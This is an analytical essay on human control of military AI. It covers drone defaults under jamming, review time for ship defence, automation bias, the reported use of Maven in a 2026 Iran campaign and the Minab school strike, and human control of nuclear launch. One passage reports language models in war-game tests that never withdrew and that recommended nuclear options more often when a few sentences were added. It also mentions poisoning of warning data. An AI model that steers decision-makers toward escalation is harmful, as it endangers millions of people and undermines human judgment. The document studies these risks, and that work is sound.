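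If a drone continues its mission after losing its link, an adversary gains less by jamming it. Continuing is a reasonable default for a surveillance drone, which can keep recording and send its pictures when the link returns. It is far more dangerous for a strike drone, because nobody can call the drone back if the two governments start talking. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive partly addressed this. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. It could still attack those targets after the link failed, so permission to attack also needs an expiry time.

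A drone could also be free to defend itself, but it would then have to decide alone what counts as an attack. If its designers count jamming as an attack, the drone may start shooting just when the jamming stops its operators from correcting it. Self-defence makes sense for a ship with a crew, but a drone has nobody on board, so losing it means losing only money and equipment. It is usually safer to let the drone evade attacks and forbid it to shoot.

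The navy also has to choose how long a drone waits before it treats the link as lost. Links often drop for a few seconds, and a drone that reacted every time would be of little use. But a drone flying at 60 metres a second covers 3.6 kilometres in one minute and 10.8 kilometres in three. If it stays on course while it waits, then when the link drops it has to be at least that far from any line it must not cross, plus room to turn.

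#### How jamming gives the enemy a choice

Boulanin and colleagues warn that an enemy can use jamming to force a change in how people control a weapon. If the enemy knows what a drone does by default when it loses its link, it can jam the link whenever it prefers that behavior to what the drone would do with the link intact.

| Default for a strike drone | If the neighbour wants the drone to leave | If the neighbour wants an incident to blame on the group |
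|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and stay | Jamming protects its forces but the drone remains for a while | Jamming gains little |
| Withdraw | Jamming works | Jamming gains little |
| Continue the attack | Jamming fails | Jamming prevents anyone from cancelling a strike |
| Defend itself | Jamming may fail | The neighbour can jam the drone, then send something close enough to draw its fire |

None of these defaults works well against both kinds of neighbour, but some losses are easier to recover from. The group can send withdrawn strike drones back in the morning but can't undo a strike, which favours holding fire and withdrawing. The group also needs a way to respond to jamming without shooting, such as sending a crewed helicopter to take over the watch, or the neighbour will keep doing it. Keeping the default secret would help only until the neighbour first tried jamming.

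Jamming can also trigger many defaults at once. If ten drones suddenly turn towards the ships, a crew that has lost contact with them might mistake them for an attack. The group can lower this risk by giving the drones separate return routes and excluding those routes from the interceptors' automatic mode.

### Rules for the naval group

The government could combine these choices in a single set of orders. The ranks and times below are illustrative. The last column describes what happens if the drones lose contact with the ships, or if the ships lose contact with the shore.

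| Action | Control point | Who decides | Authority expires after | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the group and set its aim | Objective | Defence minister | 7 days | Follow the last order until it expires, then leave the disputed water |
| Fly surveillance drones more than 12 nautical miles from the coast | Mission | Fleet commander | 24 hours | Continue for 20 minutes, then return |
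| Fly a surveillance drone closer than that | Threshold | Defence minister | One flight of up to 1 hour | Turn out to sea at once and return |
| Launch armed strike drones | Activation | Commodore | 3 hours | Hold fire and return |
| Set interceptors to automatic | Activation | Ship's captain | 30 minutes | Keep defending the ship, up to 12 shots |
| Use a strike drone against a boat that is firing on the group | Engagement | Commodore | One target, 5 minutes | Hold fire and return |
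| Jam the neighbour's radar | Threshold | Fleet commander | 10 minutes | Stop jamming when the time is up |
| Strike a target on land | Threshold | Head of government | One target, 30 minutes | Hold fire and return |
| Extend any permission | Renewal | Whoever granted it | The same period again | Let the permission lapse |
| Call off the drones | Stopping | Any watch officer | No expiry; the commodore can reverse it | Drones out of contact follow their own defaults |

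The head of government decides whether to strike targets on land, which is the most dangerous act. Setting the interceptors to automatic is also dangerous, but a captain can't wait for a minister while missiles approach. Every permission to fire or jam expires within 30 minutes.

Suppose the neighbour starts jamming at two in the morning, cutting the links to the drones and the shore. After a minute, the strike drones turn back without firing. The surveillance drones keep recording well away from the coast and return 20 minutes later. The commodore suspects that the jammer is on land and wants to destroy it, but only the head of government, whom nobody can reach, can approve that. When a fast boat approaches, its crew sees no armed drones overhead. The ships' crews can still fire in self-defence if the boat attacks.

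The neighbour has cleared the airspace with very little effort and may do the same the next night. The commodore also lacks information when it matters most. But nobody has died, both governments still have time to talk, and the recordings may help establish what happened.

The orders are weakest for the interceptors. Once a captain sets them to automatic, they may fire several times before anyone makes another decision. The neighbour could send a fast, unarmed drone to provoke a shot, then complain that the group fired first. The 12-shot limit restricts how many shots a mistake can lead to, but an enemy could exploit it by sending 13 missiles. The captain therefore needs a way to authorise more shots from the ship, and may have only seconds to decide whether the thirteenth object is a missile.

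## What happens when events move faster than a person can review them?

How long a captain has to judge an approaching object depends on how far away the radar detects it, how fast it flies, and how long identification and interception take. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship's radar detects a missile 40 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 133 seconds. The crew needs 30 seconds to identify it, and an interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach it, which leaves the captain 63 seconds to decide.

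If each review takes 20 seconds, one operator can check three objects in a minute. If the radar shows twenty, seventeen go unchecked. If one of the twenty is an airliner, an operator who picks three at random has a 15 percent chance of checking it. Software could direct the operator to the objects it classified with the lowest confidence, but that helps only if the airliner is among them.

The same assumptions give very different results at other distances and speeds:

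| Distance when seen | Speed | Time to arrival | Time left for a decision | Objects one operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 300 m/s | 67 seconds | None | 0 |
| 40 km | 300 m/s | 133 seconds | 63 seconds | 3 |
| 80 km | 300 m/s | 267 seconds | 197 seconds | 9 |
| 40 km | 900 m/s | 44 seconds | None | 0 |
| 80 km | 900 m/s | 89 seconds | 19 seconds | 0 |

Seven operators could divide the twenty objects among themselves, if the ship had seven available. One operator could get through all twenty by spending three seconds on each, but that is barely enough time to read a label and press a button. The time allowed for review doesn't include a call ashore, so whoever knows how the negotiations are going will not take part in the decision.

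### The USS Vincennes

More time does not guarantee a better decision. On 3 July 1988, the American Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its data showed an aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. An operator had also picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Once some of the crew believed an F-14 was coming, they fitted later information to that belief. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment" and thought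 stress had contributed.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That was enough time for eleven 20-second reviews of a single aircraft, but he was also directing a gun battle, and every review would have relied on the same mistaken reports. A narrow automatic rule might have done better. If the crew had set Aegis to fire only on descending aircraft, it would not have fired.

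Iran called the attack deliberate, but the shooting did not widen the war. Iran accepted a cease-fire with Iraq two weeks later, and some historians think it did so partly because it feared a larger war with the United States.

### The Patriot batteries

In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado after believing the battery's computer, which had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 board of inquiry report, close to the 63 seconds in the invented budget. The computer's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado did not reply to the battery's electronic challenge, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not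 yet arrived, so the crew could not easily compare its picture of the sky with anyone else's.

The board found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and neglected false alarms. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

Eleven days later, a Patriot killed the American Navy pilot Nathan White, an incident Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018). Commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby. When a battery's screen showed a missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without any human decision after the order to prepare them.

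In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control. That would have helped in Iraq, but the crew of the *Vincennes* were already heavily involved and would have done better to believe their computer. Operators need some way to tell which of the machine's outputs are wrong, and a reason to act on their doubts, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he rejected a false warning of American missiles.

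### Experiments on automation bias

Rules for military AI often assume that the human approving a machine's output will catch its mistakes. Several recent experiments have tested this assumption by measuring automation bias.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to a targeting decision. In its two experiments, more than 500 participants in total played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, and then one of the images again without its mark. They decided whether it showed an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion, and could change their minds before choosing whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about two thirds of the time. Their first answers were right about 70 percent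 of the time and their final answers only about 50 percent, no better than chance.

Some designers hope to reduce automation bias by making people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this and still deferred to the machine. However, they saw the images so briefly that they had good reason to doubt their memories, whereas an analyst with a photograph can look at it again.

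Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
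|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying friendly and enemy aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore leave an officer more trusting of AI than no course would, at least if it teaches what the system can do but little about how it fails.

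None of these participants was under fire or answering to a commander who wanted the strike approved. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) criticizes standard tests of AI models for the same gap, since they reveal little about how people use the models under time pressure and in a hierarchy. The size of the effect in combat is unknown. It could be smaller for crews who have seen their equipment fail, or larger for crews who could die within a minute if they guess wrong.

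### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials said the military used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven is a decision-support system that the American company Palantir built to combine intelligence from many sources. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

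Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said under oath that the military used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, Task & Purpose reports. That is about one target every three minutes. In his May testimony to Congress, *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) put the total at more than 13,000 targets and wrote that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

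This doesn't prove that anyone's review lasted only seconds. Stanley says analysts used to swivel between eight disconnected screens, and much of the time saved may have come from no longer having to copy information from one system to another. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when. Neither man said how long a person spent on each target or how often anyone rejected one. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the approvals were more than a formality.

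### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. An official told reporters that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, March 2026).

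The school stood beside, or possibly within, a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show that the school got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. So anyone who looked at recent pictures could have seen that the site had changed.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, although members of Congress were demanding its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Its contents are known only through officials who spoke to journalists. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI among the causes. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in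 a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

Other accounts put more of the blame on people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were to recheck old intelligence, and the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about it, according to the same article. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was neither. It also cites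 Reuters' finding that the school appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings. A program that checked every target against public listings might have prevented the strike.

| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The US military used AI to help choose and rank targets in Iran | Public statements and sworn testimony from officials | Established |
| An American missile hit the school | A preliminary US assessment, described by officials | Well supported, though by September Washington had not publicly accepted responsibility |
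| The target information was out of date | Satellite images and officials' accounts | Well supported |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Officials' accounts of an unpublished review | Reported, but nobody outside can check it |
| An AI system picked out the school as a target | No published finding, and some sources deny it | Unproven |

Headlines have blurred these distinctions. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives only AI as a cause in its title, but the article lists several, including staff cuts.

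Washington had chosen to begin the war, so the strike did not start it, but the way the mistake got through matters for escalation. If the same mistake happened in a crisis, and an old file described an embassy or a neighbouring country's radar station as an enemy headquarters, the resulting strike could draw another country into the conflict as an enemy.

#### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on these questions in Washington, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none was a serving military official. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they told the commission human approval may not be enough to ensure control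 over decisions that rely on AI. They gave expert opinion about a general danger, and the hearing did not establish what Maven had done at Minab.

One of the witnesses, the ethicist Joe Chapa, had argued two years earlier that people should stop using the phrase "human in the loop". In *The End of the Loop*, the American military lawyer DiNapoli (2026) takes up Chapa's point that whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws it. An officer who approves a strike is in the loop if the process in question is the strike, but arrives near the end if the process is the production of the target list. DiNapoli adds that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement.

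There is little evidence from other campaigns. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the United States introduced an early version of Maven there, though this doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. It found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. Even the military may not know whether AI was used in a particular strike. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

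### The military case for speed

Armed forces have a serious reason to accept these risks. Officers often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and expect the side that completes it faster to win. ABC 17 News quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, as saying that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must complete this cycle. DiNapoli recounts that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then responsible for defending North America, told senators in 2020 that some systems should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that forces could decide "at the speed of relevance".

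Under this time budget, a crew that reviews the missile once can launch an interceptor after 50 seconds, learn at 90 seconds whether it hit, and still have time to launch another if it missed. A second review would delay the first launch to 70 seconds, so a second interceptor would arrive too late. If each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, the extra review lowers the chance of stopping the missile from 96 percent to 80 percent. The crew may reasonably decide to skip the second review.

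The argument also holds for mobile missile launchers, which may drive away within minutes, but it is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. A commander may want to hit every fixed site in the first hours, before people and equipment leave. That requires fast strikes, but analysts can check the targets weeks earlier. The New York Times (2026) notes that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war, though the attacker chooses when the war begins.

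Suppose all 13,000 targets in Iran were fixed sites and an analyst needs one hour to check each one properly. Two hundred analysts working eight hours a day could check them all in just over eight days. They could not have checked targets that appeared during the fighting this way, but the school was not one of those.

### Granting authority in advance

When there will be no time for a decision, a force can make it beforehand. Pre-delegation lets a system or a junior officer act without asking once stated conditions are met. A captain might authorise interceptors for the next 30 minutes against anything that flies below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and straight at the ship. The captain can then make the decision calmly, without using any of the 63 seconds.

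Its drawback is that the captain decides without seeing the object. The conditions substitute for a judgment that the object is a missile, and they work well only while nothing else nearby flies like one. An ally might send low-flying jets through the area. Or the two governments might agree to stop fighting. The object may still be a missile then, but the captain's superiors would want to know about it before anything else happened. In both cases the conditions are still met, so the system fires as instructed and nothing on the crew's display looks wrong.

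Permissions that expire limit how much can change after an approval, but they don't correct information that was already old when the approval was given. At Minab, a commander could have approved the strike one minute before launch and still relied on a description of the site that was about ten years out of date.

A force could therefore date the facts about a target as well as the permission to strike it. Software could refuse any fixed target whose identity no person had checked within, say, 90 days, which only requires comparing two dates. If CNN's sources are right, an alert is not enough because busy people dismiss alerts, so the software would have to block the strike until a named senior officer overrode it. Even a small error rate matters at this scale, since serious errors in 1 percent of 13,000 target files would lead to 130 bad strikes.

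#### Does an unsupervised weapon extend its user's will?

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) offers the fullest defence of setting limits in advance. He argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. In his view, critics who demand human control over each attack are proposing "a ban in disguise" on such weapons.

Wood starts from the claim that machines do not decide anything and only execute processes that people have set up. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that control belongs in the policy loop. Users can narrow what a weapon might do by choosing its hardware, its sensors, where and when it operates, and the level of certainty required before it attacks. He describes an anti-tank weapon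 that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibration but can't distinguish them from bulldozers. A competent user would keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night when farmers are asleep.

Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if the user understands it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, because everything it does then follows from what the user wanted. The user can be in control even though some risk remains, just as a soldier controls a grenade thrown into a building where there might be civilians. A "will-offloading" system, by contrast, leads people to hand over their own judgment. Wood's main example is decision-support software, because people see its recommendation first and then reason from it. On this account, a soldier who launches an unsupervised weapon may be more in control than an analyst who approves every target on a computer's list.

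Limits set in advance can fail when the facts behind them change. Suppose a commander sends out an anti-tank weapon at midnight to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square before four o'clock. At one o'clock the governments agree to a cease-fire, and the enemy's tanks begin to withdraw through that square. The weapon stays within every limit, because these are real tanks in the right place at a permitted hour, but destroying them starts the war again.

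Wood anticipates part of this. He concedes that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight, and holds that nobody ever has full control over outcomes. He also wants narrow limits on area and time, and more precautions as the delay between launch and impact grows. But four hours, unlike a bullet's flight, is long enough for a government to change its mind. The weapon is still carrying out the commander's will as it was at midnight, although by one o'clock the commander wants the opposite and has no way to communicate with it.

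So the argument is stronger on responsibility than on escalation. The commander launched the weapon knowing that nobody could recall it, and can fairly be held responsible for that choice. But a rival who has just lost a column of tanks during a cease-fire cares more about whether the attack will continue. Wood's position is convincing for an interceptor that is active for a few minutes, because the question of who is responsible is then almost the same as the question of whether the attack can be stopped. The two questions differ when a weapon hunts for hours during negotiations, since the commander can be responsible for an attack that nobody is able to stop.

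The Minab strike is a different test of the argument, because the facts had changed before anyone approved it. The missiles too carried out a decision whose limits people had set beforehand, although they did not choose their own targets. The user in Wood's example knows that the weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers, and so takes precautions. The people who approved the Minab strike apparently did not know that their description of the site was wrong, so they could not guard against the error. Wood's standard requires users to foresee the outcome reasonably well, and by that standard they may not have been in control, despite approving the strike. If some of them assumed that Maven would catch old data, Wood would call that offloading.

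### Automatic pauses

A pause stops a system after a set event, such as a number of shots or the loss of a vessel, long enough for a person to review the situation. It has to be much longer than the five-second pause that steadied trading in the flash crash. If two groups of boats reply to each other every ten seconds, a ten-minute pause prevents 60 replies and gives both commanders time to call their capitals.

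Waiting can also improve the evidence. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot crew had used more of its minute. But pausing is most dangerous when only one side does it. A boat that holds its fire for a minute while its rival shoots every ten seconds takes six unanswered shots. Rivals could agree in peacetime that a radio signal would start a pause for both. Each would be tempted to fire one last time just before the signal, or to use the pause to bring up more boats. The agreement would have to forbid movement as well as shooting, and it would have to exempt interceptors, or a missile already in the air would hit a ship forbidden to stop it.

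A military can pause its own air campaign without anyone else's consent. If the US military had paused for six hours after every 1,000 targets in Iran, it would have paused 12 times before reaching 13,000, for three days in total. Analysts could have used each pause to look for mistakes in the previous batch before the military repeated them in the next. Iran could also have used the pauses to move launchers and repair air defences, and commanders would have weighed that risk against mistakes they did not yet know about.

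### Keeping forces further apart

Detecting objects farther away gives everyone more time without requiring trust in anyone's software. Using the figures in the time budget, every extra 10 kilometres adds 33 seconds. To review all twenty objects, one operator would need 400 seconds, plus 70 for identification and interception, so the ship would have to detect them at 141 kilometres. If the missiles were three times as fast, it would have to detect them at 423 kilometres.

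Few disputed waters are that wide. The Strait of Hormuz is about 39 kilometres across at its narrowest point, so two fleets that both want to use it can't stay even 40 kilometres apart, the distance in the original example. The radar also has to detect a missile from that far away, and one that skims the waves may stay below the horizon until it is close, however far away it was launched.

Separation also burdens the two sides unequally. A coastal state's territory is fixed, so a visiting fleet does most of the withdrawing, and its government may see that as conceding the dispute. The visiting side also loses sight of what the other is doing, which can make it more nervous. Separation is easiest for unmanned boats and drones, because no crew has to give up a position it has defended. These are also the craft most likely to react to one another before anyone notices.

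### Forbidding tasks that nobody can review

The last option is not to give a machine any task that moves too fast for a person to check. In June 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Congress to require that a human operator approve every target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Like Article 36's demand for adequate information, this requirement would rule out reflexive approval.

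If the rule applied to everything, it would also prevent most missile defence. In the time budget, seventeen of the twenty objects would get no genuine judgment, and a crew that obeyed the rule could not fire at them. Wood's complaint about disguised bans is fair here. An exception for defence against missiles would solve most of the problem if it covered only objects with no one on board. On paper, that condition would have protected Flight 655 and the Tornado, but the crews that shot them down believed they were under attack, and the Patriot's computer had labelled the Tornado a missile.

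The rule is much less of a burden for planned strikes on fixed sites. It would slow a campaign to the pace at which analysts can examine the evidence, but a government could speed it up by hiring more analysts. ARI itself accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy where it lets a force act sooner than its enemy, but that rarely applies to strikes on fixed buildings.

A ban also needs a way to catch violations. A military that can't determine whether AI contributed to a strike can't show that a person reviewed the AI's work. It would need to log what the software proposed, which evidence the officer opened, how old that evidence was, and how many seconds the officer took to approve the proposal.

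## Is keeping a human in charge of nuclear launch enough?

Almost nobody objects to requiring a person to review every nuclear launch, although the same rule for every shot a ship fires would leave it open to missiles. The decision to launch is rare, it belongs to one leader or a few, and a mistake could kill millions of people within an hour. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the decision, since a machine that could launch by itself would take away their greatest power. The essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, from AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely ever to delegate launch to machines, but warns that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war.

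### What the nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, as Jensen and colleagues note. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The wording varies, as quotations collected in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* show:

| Who | When | Promise | What it covers |
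|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | August 2022 | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Advice, decision and execution |
| United States and China | November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| China | November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility", and all relevant weapons are under human control | Responsibility, and weapons in general |
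| India | February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| Pakistan | After a 2024 UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions |
| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general |

The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is the best known because two rivals agreed on it, but it is also one of the narrowest. Suppose a computer reports that an attack is under way and recommends a response, and a president approves it. This would satisfy the statement because a person made the decision.

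The 2022 wording is harder to satisfy because it includes "informing", which extends human control to the advice a leader receives. Pakistan accepted similar wording at a summit on military AI in 2024, and the Trump administration kept "informing" when it renewed the American pledge in May 2026. Congress chose different wording, which requires "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear orders.

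No government has explained which actions are "critical" or how much software may do before a person no longer controls them. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition.

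Agreement weakened when other countries asked for more than a promise. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell other countries how they enforce them.

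The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. All the nuclear weapon states abstained or voted against it, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). On the same day, a broader resolution that arranged informal talks on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported.

The United States voted against both UN resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this to President Trump's aim of winning a "race" for dominance in AI. Five months later, the United States repeated its own pledge to keep a human in charge of nuclear launch, so the vote doesn't show that it wants machines to launch missiles. It could accept that rule and still refuse to let other countries oversee how it follows it.

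Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution has at least given states a place to keep discussing human control, and it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. The countries pressing hardest for human control have no nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

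### From sensor to launch

A launch order comes near the end of a series of steps. Satellites and radars collect signals, and software issues a warning if the signals look like missiles. Officers assess whether the warning is real, who fired the missiles and where they are going. Staff give the leader a short list of options. The leader chooses one and proves their identity, and crews carry out the order. Every pledge covers the leader's choice, but AI could affect each step before it.

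A trained program that monitors sensor data might spot a faint launch that people would miss, or mistake something harmless for a launch. An enemy might also feed it false data. The Arms Control Association reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that such "poisoning" could lead to a hasty or misguided launch.

During assessment, AI could combine dozens of sources into a single picture. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that this "may create false confidence in the information" behind nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. A leader looking at a tidy display may not realise that two apparently separate reports came from the same satellite.

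The list of options may matter as much as the warning. A leader with a few minutes to decide will probably choose from the list rather than think of another option. If software ranks the options by how much of the enemy's force they destroy, waiting for better evidence will come last, or may not appear at all. Language models may also be poor at suggesting that a leader wait. The models in Payne's tournament never made concessions or withdrew, and in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, a few added sentences made some models recommend nuclear options more often.

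So a president could give a lawful launch order but have had little influence over it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that preventing an AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch.

Some of the danger lies outside this chain. Besides the risks to command systems, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) covers the risks from doubts about whether a country's nuclear forces would survive a first strike and from non-nuclear weapons that use AI. AI that helped one side find the other's missile submarines would revive Posen's worry, which a pledge about who gives the launch order doesn't address.

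### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker south of Moscow. His screens showed a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

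Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He knew the satellite system was new and had faults, and he had helped write the instructions for its operators. Staff watching the satellites' images could see no missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed any either, although missiles would have taken some minutes to come within their range. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

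Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he had no power to launch. His superiors would have passed an alarm up towards the Soviet leadership. A machine could do his job today without breaking the Biden–Xi statement, because a person would still decide whether to launch. But if the machine passed on the alarm, that person would be deciding after being told that five missiles were incoming. The American, British and French wording of 2022 would probably require a person in Petrov's position, if those governments count assessment as critical to informing the decision.

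Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as many accounts say, but his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation or wondered why there were only five missiles. The outcome also depended on who was on duty. Petrov was an engineer by training, and he thought that colleagues with a purely military education might have reported an attack. A pledge to keep a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person on duty will know how the satellites can fail.

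### Perimeter

In the same years, Soviet engineers were building Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. It went into service in 1985. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert and former missile launch officer, described it publicly in 1993. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, later wrote about it, and the journalist David Hoffman drew on interviews with him for *The Dead Hand* (2009).

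Their accounts agree on the main design. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on, giving a small crew in a deep bunker advance permission to launch. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the crew lost contact with the high command, the crew could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles. The Soviet military tested this relay in November 1984, when a signal from a command rocket launched an intercontinental missile from another site.

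Hoffman reports that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it, although the system's popular name, "Dead Hand", suggests a machine that fires with nobody left to stop it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter was still on duty. No public evidence supports rumours that Russia has since removed the crew, left the system permanently switched on or added modern AI.

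As described, Perimeter gives the final say to a crew poorly placed to judge. They could not ask anyone what had happened and would know little beyond what the sensors showed. The leaders would have made the main decision before any attack, which is pre-delegation. As with a captain's advance permission to fire interceptors, an event nobody had imagined might meet the stated conditions.

There is still a serious argument for Perimeter. Yarynich thought it could make leaders less hasty, because a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate doesn't have to launch on an uncertain warning. In a false alarm like the one Petrov faced, that could save millions of lives. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. One likely reason is that Russia relies more on land-based missiles and worries more about a sudden strike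 on its capital.

But survivable submarines and dispersed commanders can provide the same reassurance while keeping people involved who can still ask questions. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against any use of AI for automated retaliation.

### Could AI make warnings safer?

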